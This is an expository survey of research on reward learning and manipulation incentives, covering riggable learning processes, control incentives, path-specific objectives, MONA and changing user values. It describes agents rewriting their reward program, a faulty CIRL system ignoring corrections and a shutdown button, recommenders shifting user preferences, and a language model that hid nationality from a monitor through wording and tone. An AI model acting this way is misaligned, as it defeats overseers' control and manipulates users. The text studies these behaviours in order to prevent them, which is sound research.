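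This kind of repair is always available. Armstrong (2018) proved in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent, for any finite number of turns, to one whose only randomness is in the initial state. In the proof, the initial state includes a list of how every random event would turn out for each state, action and turn. For one of Armstrong's examples, which has two possible actions with two equally likely results each, the general construction produces 488,281,250 states, although a simpler version with eight is enough.

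The assumption that the agent always ends up certain is a more serious restriction, because it hides an ambiguity in Carey's phrase "treatment effect of D on R". R could be the correct reward function or the agent's estimate of it. Suppose the parents agree, so the prior covers only BB and DD, and the child has a third option of starting work without asking anyone, which leaves its estimate at one half for each career.

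| World | Correct reward function | Estimated probability of "banker" after asking | Estimated probability without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | banker | 1 | ½ |
| DD | doctor | 0 | ½ |

Asking has an individual effect of +½ on the estimate in BB and −½ in DD. The process is still uninfluenceable, and the η we used before still works, because a child that hasn't asked gives each world a probability of one half. The criterion must therefore require zero individual effect on the correct reward function.

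Requiring zero individual effect on the estimate would prevent the agent from learning. If the agent does nothing informative, it keeps its initial estimate in every world. If its choice of action could not change the estimate in any world, every other action would also leave it with that initial estimate.

However, it isn't enough that the agent can't influence the correct reward function, because the agent acts on its estimate of that function. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, the child moves around a small grid where it can pick up money, worth 10 under the banker function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function. It can also visit a parent, and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. This child is certain that both parents would say "doctor", but its learning process gives each career a probability of one half until a parent answers.

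The child learns to go straight for the money. It values this at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking would commit it to the doctor function, under which it could earn less than 1. Under the function that both parents favour, going for the money earns −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. The child has no influence over its parents' opinions, but its process is riggable because its estimate doesn't match what it believes about those opinions. The stability in the diary example also depends on the child's estimate changing when it reads the diary, before it has asked anyone.

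So Carey's guess holds when stated as two conditions. There must be a correct reward function on which the agent's actions have no individual effect, and the agent's estimate must be its actual belief about that function. If η gives only probabilities for some world, we can split that world into separate worlds according to what the user really wants. Armstrong did something similar in the post Carey was commenting on, treating the user's true reward function as essentially part of the environment from the agent's perspective.

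The literature sometimes conflates the average and individual conditions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) attributes the term "uninfluenceable" to Armstrong and colleagues, but explains it to mean that the *expected* output of the learning process is the same whatever the agent does. That is the average condition, and the child with four equally likely worlds satisfies it. The looser wording does little harm in the paper, because both designs it discusses under this heading make the reward function a fact that the agent cannot influence.

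### Learning a fixed reward function by Bayes' rule

The more direct of the two designs assumes that the user has an intended reward function before the agent acts, which some critics of value learning dispute. The agent can't observe this function but tries to maximise it, treating whatever the user says or does as evidence about it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the program that computes the reward mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also reach the program's settings and change them. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets the program to reward both and collects both. An agent that is learning the intended reward function goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user's corrections are trustworthy,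 and then collects diamonds. It gains nothing by changing the settings, because a setting it chose itself is no evidence of what the user wants.

The general reason, given by Everitt and Hutter (2018) in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, is that a Bayesian agent can't plan to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction. The later paper by Everitt and colleagues builds on this to argue that such an agent can have only one reason to influence the user's data, which is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim needs three assumptions. The data must not affect the rest of the world except through the agent's own actions. The intended reward function must not directly affect the state of the world, because if it did, the data might help predict what will happen. Finally, the reward must not depend on the data.

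The weak point is the *likelihood*, the probability that the agent assigns to each piece of data assuming a given reward function is the intended one. Suppose the child can pressure its mother into saying "banker". If its likelihood is accurate, it knows that under pressure she would say this whichever career she favours, so her answer leaves its estimate at one half. But if the child leaves pressure out of its likelihood and assumes that she names the career she favours nine times out of ten, her answer moves the estimate to 0.9.

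Whether the child would pressure her on purpose depends on how it plans. If it plans with the same mistaken model, it expects pressure to produce "doctor" as often as "banker", so it has no reason to apply any, though accidental pressure would still mislead it. If it plans with a better model than the one that interprets her answer, it can foresee the move from 0.5 to 0.9, and its learning process is riggable. Designers might well end up with two models, since building a system from separate components is convenient. For that case, Everitt and Hutter describe a test that allows a policy only if the expected future belief in each reward function equals the current belief. This test uses the average criterion to filter policies, and they warn that sometimes no policy will pass.

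The agent can't learn the likelihood from experience, because it never observes the intended reward function and so can't check its interpretations. The designer has to supply the likelihood. One common choice assumes that the user pursues the intended task more or less rationally, but Everitt and colleagues point out that data the agent has tampered with need not fit this assumption. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem arises even without tampering, because we can't work out what people want by watching what they do if we don't know how rational they are. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied people who are still learning to act well. They proved guarantees for some ways of inferring such people's preferences and showed that no guarantee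 is possible in other cases.

Three years before his comment about treatment effects, Carey (2017) worked out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how harmful a mistake of this general kind could be. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI system tries to maximise a person's reward while learning from the person what that reward is. In Carey's game, the reward depends on a hidden number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The system can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ and recommends an option. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, which makes the system value the risky option at 2 + 52θ.

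The faulty system prefers the risky option for both values of θ, so nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. It loses 50 whenever θ is 1, which happens in 5% of all games. These losses average 2.5 per game, more than the other 95% can earn. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience and the system cannot bypass the button, the person can earn 0.9 on average. The faulty system never manipulates anybody and cannot affect θ, so an agent can meet the criterion by its own assessment and still ignore every correction.

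A simpler estimate of a person's preferences is sometimes safer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) compares a robot that acts optimally on its prior and likelihood with one that uses only the preferences that best fit the person's orders. If both make the same wrong assumption about how often the person errs, the simpler robot still acts as it would have without the mistake, but the optimal robot may not. The paper also notes that a robot with the wrong set of candidate preferences may do better by just obeying.

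Full Bayesian learning also requires a lot of computation. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the planning required by cooperative designs like Carey's is still intractable while a robot is running, despite an exponential improvement in the method. The paper gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants.

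### The reward function that would have resulted

The other design starts from any learning process, however riggable, and makes it uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues introduce it with the example of an envelope. If designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence which function that is. If they tell it to maximise the one that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. But they can also tell it to maximise the reward function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what would have been there otherwise.

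To make this precise, the designer picks a default policy π₀ and defines

P(R | η_{π₀}, μ) = Σ_{h_n} P(h_n | π₀, μ) × P(R | h_n, ρ).

We run the default policy in world μ, see what the original process ρ would have learned, and take that as the correct reward function for μ. The result depends only on the world and on a policy that the designer has already chosen, so the agent's actual behaviour doesn't affect it. In the transplant table, this would mean changing each patient's outcome with treatment to match their outcome without it. Both columns would then be the same, so every individual effect would be zero.

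If the default in the parents example is to ask the mother, the correct career is "banker" in BB and BD and "doctor" in the other two worlds. The child may still ask the father, but his answer matters only as evidence of what the mother would say. If all four worlds are equally likely, his answer provides no such evidence, and the child's estimate of the probability that "banker" is correct stays at one half. If the parents usually agree, asking him is useful because his answer helps predict hers.

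Everitt and colleagues draw this design as a *twin network*, a causal diagram containing two copies of most variables. One copy represents what happens under the agent's actual policy, and the other what would have happened under the default. The agent's reward comes from applying the reward function in the default copy to the events in the actual copy. A change to the actual reward function therefore helps the agent only as evidence about the reward function in the default copy. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, suppose the default is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the program would then have rewarded diamonds, so it collects them.

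This design doesn't need a likelihood linking the user's data to hidden intentions. Everitt and Hutter note that the component that learns the reward function doesn't have to be Bayesian, as long as the agent can work out what data it would have received under another policy. To do that, the agent needs a causal model of how people produce feedback. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn such a model if the mechanisms behind the feedback are stable and work the same way under the agent's policy and under the default. If the agent has changed how its user thinks, it can no longer learn from that user how an unchanged user would have replied.

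The default policy also matters a great deal. If the default is to ask nobody, the child will never favour either career, because asking nobody would have left the original process at one half each. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent can't request the particular information it needs, and gets it only if the default policy would have happened to reach a situation that produced it. They suggest a default that seeks out knowledge or acts at random. Such a policy would yield more varied feedback than one that does nothing, but it would also disturb the user more, and the default was meant to show what the user would want if left alone.

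The agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose the default is to stand still, and the agent breaks a vase while carrying diamonds. The user, who had never thought about vases, changes the reward function to penalise breaking them. If the agent had stood still, no vase would have broken and the user would not have made the change, so the agent carries on as before. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of the design. They also list the risk that a direct Bayesian learner will wrongly dismiss a correction as uninformative. They suggest letting the user replace the whole learning process, and building the agent to plan as if this will never happen, so that it has no reason to resist the replacement.

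### Wrong lessons and forced answers

A process can be uninfluenceable and still teach the agent the wrong thing. Examples in *Reward function learning* include a process that never changes its estimate, one that finds out what an adult wants and tells the agent to do the opposite, and one that takes its instructions from an infant who answers at random, as long as the answer doesn't depend on what the agent does. The definition requires there to be a fact for the agent to discover, but the designer has to pick the right one.

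The definition also does not limit how the agent may discover which reward function is correct. Both designs give the agent a reason to seek information, which is usually what designers want. But Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about the user's preferences. If the interrogation gets a true answer, it has no effect on which reward function is correct, so it violates neither the individual criterion nor the average one. The agent in the earlier coin example gained 0.5 by looking at a coin that had already landed. If the coin were in somebody's locked house, that agent would break in to look at it, unless the reward functions it was choosing between already penalised the break-in by more than 0.5.

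## Removing the incentive instead of the influence

A system that recommends posts can hardly avoid affecting its users' tastes, because people often grow to like what they see. A rule against any effect on users' preferences would forbid almost every useful recommendation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed a more permissive rule that lets the agent affect preferences as long as it gains nothing by doing so.

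Farquhar and colleagues designed the rule for *delicate state*, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may have no defensible ranking of beliefs or may not trust themselves to write one down. Another is the program that computes the agent's reward, since an agent that changes the program may also delete the penalty for changing it. A third is the price of an asset, which the law may forbid anyone to influence deliberately in either direction. They call the rest of the state *robust*, and the agent is free to pursue reward through it.

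### Control incentives

An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable X if it can gain reward by changing X, because X lies on a causal path from its action to its reward. Everitt and colleagues define this exactly using two quantities. E[U] is the agent's expected total reward when it follows a best policy. E[U_{X_a}] is its expected total reward if it still followed that policy but X took the value it would have had after some other action a. The agent has a control incentive if, for every best policy, the two differ for some a in some situation the agent might face.

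Carey and colleagues point out that such a difference is an average *natural indirect effect*, the part of an action's effect on reward that passes through X. The definition therefore relies on an average effect, as unriggability does, but it is an effect on the agent's reward instead of on X itself.

In the parents example, let X be the reward function that the child learns. If all four worlds are equally likely, a child that asks its mother expects a reward of 5.5. It would also expect 5.5 if it asked her but learned the function that the father's answer would have given. So it has no control incentive, although its choice of parent changes the function in two of the four worlds. A child that is certain that it is in world BD has a control incentive, because it gets 10 from the mother's answer and would get 1 from the father's.

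If an agent's actions have no individual effect on X in any world, it can't gain anything through X, so the individual criterion rules out control incentives. A zero average effect on X doesn't always rule them out. For example, posts that push half the users towards one opinion and half towards its opposite might leave the average opinion unchanged but make all the users easier to predict.

Designers can often check for control incentives without any numbers by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and decisions and rewards have their own symbols. Everitt and colleagues proved that a control incentive on X is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. In an example from *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones would like to control the weather because he cares about his grass, but he has no control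 incentive on the weather because none of his decisions affect it. For the recommender, a chain runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so an incentive is possible, but the diagram alone can't establish that it exists. The parents example has the same kind of chain whatever the child's prior, but only some priors give the child an incentive.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can *intentionally* cause an outcome only if such a chain exists. Intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns what the best policies can gain or lose. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say they want an agent that does not intend to affect the delicate state, rather than one that tries to keep it constant.

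### Scoring an action as if preferences had taken their default course

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive by changing what the agent maximises. They use *path-specific effects*, which Pearl defined in 2001 to measure how one variable affects another along chosen causal paths. For example, putting a lecture online may change students' test results both directly and by changing attendance. We can exclude the effect through attendance by comparing results with the lecture online and offline, while holding attendance at what it would have been offline.

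Let Z be the delicate state, a the action that the agent is considering, and ā a *default action*. The agent scores a in four steps:

1. Assume a policy π for all later actions.
2. Work out how Z would evolve if the agent took the default action now. Call this course Z_ā.
3. Work out what would happen if the agent took action a instead, with the same background noise, but make Z follow the course Z_ā.
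4. Add up the rewards from the third step.

The score is U_{π, a, Z_ā}, the total reward from action a with the delicate state Z as it would have been under the default action ā. Subtracting the total reward under ā gives the path-specific effect of a. This doesn't change which action scores highest, because it subtracts the same amount from every score. The agent can't raise a score by changing Z, because every action is scored with the same Z_ā. In the diagram, the method deletes the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and the robust state, so no chain of arrows leads from the decision through Z to a reward.

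To estimate Z_ā, Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate a default policy that the designers trust. A cruder method is to write a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, and the crudest is to assume it doesn't change. Each method removes the incentive, even if the estimate is inaccurate, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The agent can take the long path, try the short path, or barge the person into the water.

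| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | reward 1, ends | reward 1, ends |
| Short path | nothing happens | reward 10, ends |
| Barge | person goes into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10. If we instead make the person's position the delicate state, we calculate scores as if that position stays as it is. With the person on the path, the short path scores 0 even if the agent barges first, so the agent takes the long path for a score of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the calculation starts from the new position, so the short path scores 10 and the agent takes it.

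Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barges by accident and then takes the short path. To compare the agents, they added a penalty of 11 for barging that was not part of any agent's objective. The ordinary agent scores −1, the path-specific agent scores 1, and the agent that sometimes acts at random averages 0.9. The method is for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty, although designers could just penalise barging in this simple example.

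### Influence without a motive

Reader comments under Armstrong and Gorman (2021), *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of this approach, include an example in which the objective prevents manipulation. A website offers a user five links in turn, and the user leaves after declining one. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on any link about cats and a 40% chance of clicking on the first link about pandas. Reading about pandas changes the user's opinion of them, and the user then clicks on every further panda link. The expected number of clicks is:

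| Links offered | Actual clicks | Clicks if opinions stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary agent offers pandas because it compares 0.97 with 2.00. A path-specific agent compares 0.97 with 0.66 and offers cats.

Suppose users like pandas a little more to begin with and click on the first panda link 60% of the time. Five panda links would then bring 1.38 clicks even if nobody's opinion changed, so the path-specific agent offers them. It gets 3 clicks on average, but the additional 1.62 played no part in its choice. Offering pandas instead of cats changes the opinions of 60% of users, so the average effect is 0.6, and each of those users has an individual effect of 1. The agent passes the incentive test but fails both effect criteria.

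*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the term *impact incentive* for such side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable sufficiently far from its value under a baseline policy, whether or not the agent benefits. In the diagram, this is possible whenever the variable and some reward are both downstream of the decision, even if no chain connects the two.

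Designers could instead penalise the agent for moving preferences away from a baseline. Carey notes that this gives the agent a control incentive on preferences, since it gains by keeping them near the baseline. If political content creators were drawing users towards extremism, an agent with the penalty would try to suppress their posts. A path-specific agent would not, but it would also leave users free to discover new interests. Carey favours the penalty when designers can specify how preferences ought to behave, and the path-specific objective when they worry about deliberate manipulation.

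Carey also gives an example, due to Christiano, in which the incentive depends on how we describe the agent. A *Q-learner* learns to predict the reward that each action will bring, then takes the action with the highest prediction. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it can have a control incentive on the future state of its surroundings, because that state affects the reward. If we treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, its goal is a high predicted reward. The future state doesn't affect the prediction, so the control incentive disappears. Both descriptions are of the same physical system, so the average and individual effects of its actions on the future state are the same. A designer who relies on the incentive test therefore needs a reason to prefer one description, and Carey leaves this to further research.

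### A simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tried the objective in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a sample of users, and a small neural network chooses an article for each. The probability of a click is the user's current interest in that type of article, and each click earns a reward of 1. Clicking makes a type of user more loyal, so the simulation draws that type more often. Users also become more interested in the types of article they see.

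Twenty copies of this environment run for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, clones of the best-scoring networks replace the worst-scoring ones. Under ordinary training, the networks gradually encourage predictable users to visit more often and develop even more predictable tastes.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they assumed that a recommender may properly build loyalty by giving good service. They computed the scores for the cloning stage as if preferences had followed a default course. They tried three defaults, in which preferences stayed where they started, changed as they would under random recommendations, or shifted slightly towards each user type's favourite type of article.

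Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences. Accuracy and the change in loyalty stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. The default based on random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two.

But preferences still drifted, to some extent even when the articles were chosen at random. A random policy has no goal, so an incentive can't have caused this drift. It happens because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender increases the drift because it shows each user the same topics more often.

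An older remedy from Krueger and colleagues had the same problem. It moves the networks to different environments at every step, so that a network doesn't benefit from the changes it caused. This reduced drift at first, but only because the networks learned more slowly. They eventually became more accurate and caused more drift.

### Stability

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily with the right pressure in the right places, but which a person can fumble with, or even use as a mallet, without opening it.

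The simulation shows that the objective can work as intended and still allow the harm it was meant to prevent. It doesn't show how stable real preferences are, because its designers chose the rule that makes the simulated preferences unstable. Proving a state stable is much harder than proving it unstable, which takes only one example of ordinary behaviour that harms it. Any manipulable state can be harmed by some behaviour, so the designer has to argue that the agent won't come across that behaviour while pursuing something else.

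According to Farquhar and colleagues, stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes the reward. They suggest that it may also hold for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. The second suggestion is more doubtful, and they describe a case in which it would fail. The content that users find most interesting, given their current worldview, might also radicalise them. A recommender would then radicalise people by serving their current interests.

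Armstrong and Gorman describe a further difficulty, in which the agent still acts as if it had the incentive. For example, a mobile game matches a new player against a much stronger opponent who carries an expensive, flashy weapon. The player loses, blames the difference in weapons and buys that weapon, although it is no better than a cheap longsword. To prevent this, the designers score each match as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

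The method works if the flashy weapon is another sword. Either opponent teaches the player the same thing about using swords, so the agent predicts that a player with an unchanged ranking would buy the cheaper sword. But if the flashy weapon is a mace, watching it in use changes the player's ranking and also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. The agent never sees a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks it equal to the longsword, and the score depends on what such a player would buy. The data fit two models equally well, one in which the ranking determines the purchase and one in which the player's skill does. An agent with the second model predicts that the player will buy the mace whatever the ranking, so it keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

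In a comment, a researcher who helped develop control incentives agreed that an agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. A reply argued that the problem is more dangerous, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

The score combines what happens after action a with how preferences would have changed after ā. Designers can simulate both by running the same case twice with the same noise, but a real user can go through only one.

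For a decision with a single step, experiments can still be enough if the noise affecting preferences is independent of the noise affecting everything else. Designers can then measure how a affects the robust state in one group of users, measure how ā affects preferences in another, and combine the results.

Over several steps this no longer works. Suppose the first post determines whether a user stays on the site. Staying leads to more clicks, which the score should include. It also exposes the user to more posts, which change the user's opinions, and the score should exclude this change. Consider a user who would stay after a but leave after ā. To compute the score, we have to count the clicks this user would make after staying, but give the user the opinions they would have after leaving. An experiment can estimate how many users stay after each action, but not how many would stay after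 one and leave after the other. The same problem arose with the pairs of outcomes in the transplant table.

Farquhar and colleagues rely here on a theorem from 2005. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved that experiments can't determine a path-specific effect if the action affects a variable that then affects the outcome along both a path the designer keeps and one the designer cuts. In the example, that variable is whether the user stays.

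Further assumptions can fill the gap. Carey cites 2022 work in which Carroll and colleagues infer users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour, then use those opinions to estimate what the users would have clicked on. The problem remains for a penalty on the distance between one user's actual and default preferences, but a penalty that compares only the overall distribution of preferences under two policies can avoid it, because experiments can measure each distribution separately.

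### Earlier designs as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier safety proposals amount to path-specific objectives with different choices of delicate state and default. For counterfactual reward functions, the delicate state is the reward function, and a default policy determines how it changes. They put the uninfluenceable design from the *Pitfalls* paper in the same category.

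That design satisfies the individual criterion, while a path-specific recommender may not, because we count different variables in the two cases. With counterfactual reward functions, the designers count only the function that would have resulted under the default. They can disregard the actual one because a reward function's only purpose is to guide the agent. A recommender's designers can likewise score posts by the preferences a user would have had, but the actual preferences still count because they are the ones the user ends up with.

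*Decoupled approval*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, also fits the scheme. The agent takes one action but receives feedback on another, which it draws separately from the same policy. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback so that every score is high, the agent doesn't learn to prefer that action, because the high score is credited to the action drawn for evaluation. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the feedback mechanism is the delicate state, and the default policy is the agent's current policy with a fresh random draw.

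A third design learns a model of a user's preferences, freezes it, and rewards the agent according to the frozen model. This design assumes that the delicate state, here the user's preferences, does not change.

### Removing incentives over the whole future

Path-specific objectives require designers to identify the delicate state in advance and to estimate its default course. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid both requirements by removing the agent's incentive to control anything beyond its current step. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent is trained to maximise

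r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how much action a improves the prospects for later steps. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove, using the same kind of diagram, that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval for its current step, for example by misleading the person who gives it. Its actions can also affect the future in any way the overseer approves or fails to foresee, so MONA doesn't guarantee a zero effect of either kind.

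In one experiment, the researchers used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to assess synthetic loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in its wording and scored higher than should have been possible without it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. A model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

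Manipulation returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In one variant, the researchers gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and used its decision as the approval. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and they note that MONA doesn't address manipulation that takes only one step.

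*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with an imperfect overseer. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the data released with the original experiments, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA with perfect approval reduced this to zero. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

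This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath suggests recommender systems as a further test, since they can shift users' preferences gradually over many steps. MONA's short horizon would suit that problem, but the overseer would have to judge what is genuinely valuable to the user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt designed path-specific objectives so that nobody would have to specify that judgement.

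## The view that some influence on values is legitimate

People go to tutors, coaches and therapists to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a therapy chatbot or an educational assistant. A rule against any effect on what users want, whether on average or in each case, would stop such systems from doing their job. A path-specific objective would let the change happen but prevent the agent from aiming for it.

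Some researchers therefore want to separate good influence from bad instead of ruling out both. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, describes how an AI system can fail by illegitimately causing a change in values or by preventing a legitimate one. A zero-effect rule guards against both failures if designers measure the effect against what would have happened without the system. But the rule also stops the system from helping with a legitimate change that would not have happened otherwise.

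### Whether values exist before anyone asks

Uninfluenceability assumes that the correct reward function is settled before the agent acts. In the comments under Armstrong's 2017 post *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter sketched two opposing positions on whether a person's values are settled in that way. The optimist takes Christiano's line that the standard methods already assume they are settled. For example, inverse reinforcement learning infers values from behaviour by assuming that the values caused it. The pessimist replies that a person's terminal values, the things they value for their own sake, don't exist yet because people construct them by reflecting over time. On this view, an agent that treats them as a historical fact will learn the wrong ones.

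The commenter thought the pessimist was right about only some values. *Narrow* values concern things like having a nice time now or staying in control of one's AI systems, and most of these plausibly exist at the start. *Ambitious* values concern how the universe should be in the long run, and people probably don't have these in enough detail to act on.

A second commenter objected that values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs. We can interpret that algorithm in several inconsistent ways, but some interpretations are more natural than others, and a preference for simplicity should pick out the ones we would accept. The commenter also asked why anyone should care how a long process of reflection turns out if their values appear only at the end. Anyone who cares must already have a value, so in that sense the values exist now.

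The first commenter then admitted confusing terminal values with ambitious ones, but kept the main point that the brain's algorithm produces both a person's behaviour and, after reflection, their ambitious values. Those values can't have caused the earlier behaviour, so an agent that tries to infer them from that behaviour will go wrong. Caring about the reflection is a narrow value, which can exist from the start.

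Even if values are implicit in the brain, they may depend on what the agent does, because an algorithm's output depends on its input. Suppose a woman would come to care most about wild nature after ten years of talking with her friends, but most about settling other planets after ten years of talking with an AI system. Both outcomes are implicit in her brain today, and the agent's actions affect which one she reaches. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process has to specify which conversations count, which again means choosing a default policy. Armstrong made a related point in the thread, that narrow values are the same in many counterfactual situations, whereas ambitious values depend on the details.

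In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence from psychology and economics that even everyday preferences are partly made on the spot. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear the chance of survival than when they hear the equivalent chance of death. After making a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they want is itself an intervention in their preferences.

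This evidence is awkward for the individual criterion. In the parents example, each parent has an answer ready before the child speaks. If the answer also depends on how the child phrases the question, the child can influence its career even when both parents would always agree. The evidence is less of a problem for abstract values such as security and benevolence, which Kanwal and Tran describe as relatively persistent. But those values don't uniquely determine what a person will choose, so an agent that knew them would still have to fill in the details.

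### A reward function inside the changing state

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of a person whose values change. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent's action changes the state of the world, and a single fixed reward function scores the result. Their model adds the person's *cognitive state* θ, which covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the transition rule

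T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability of the next world state s and the next cognitive state θ, given the present ones and the agent's action a. They call this a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. A reward function in this model can score actions at times when the person is in some other cognitive state, so people can have opinions about how the agent should treat them after they have changed their minds.

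Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probability distribution over the person's sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁ and so on, compared with a policy that does nothing. They call the reward "uninfluenceable" if no policy influences the person. This condition is weaker than the one Armstrong and colleagues gave the same name. It compares two distributions, so opposite effects in different possible worlds can cancel. In the parents example with four equally likely worlds, the career function meets Carroll and colleagues' condition but not Armstrong and colleagues'.

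The main example is about a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| Action | Natural Bob's score | Conspiracy theorist Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the agent maximises the sum of Bob's scores, using whichever reward function he has at each step. Doing nothing for T steps gives a total of 10T. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step gives −100 at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100T − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing gives the higher total, 20 compared with 0. Over three steps, converting Bob gives the higher total, 100 compared with 30, and the gap grows with each additional step. Natural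 Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing him conspiracy theories is best under one of his reward functions, and always showing them is best under the other.

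The ambiguity remains even if designers treat Bob's cognitive state as an ordinary part of the world and write a single reward function that depends on it, because they must still decide how that function scores the step that converts him. If it uses his opinion at the time, it gives the same sum as before. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can turn any DR-MDP into an ordinary decision process, but they must first choose how to score whole histories.

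Another objection is that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should give it a penalty that grows with the number of steps. But the other Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Supposing that Bob has a single "true" reward function behind the two doesn't help either. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one exists, and argue that designers couldn't find it if it did, because they would need either a complete model of Bob's biases or answers from an ideally informed and impartial Bob, who isn't available.

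### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment for a person whose values change. Each notion uses the person's reward functions in a different way to score the agent.

| Notion | How it scores the agent | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the reward function the person has at each step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
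| Final reward | By the one the person ends up with | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
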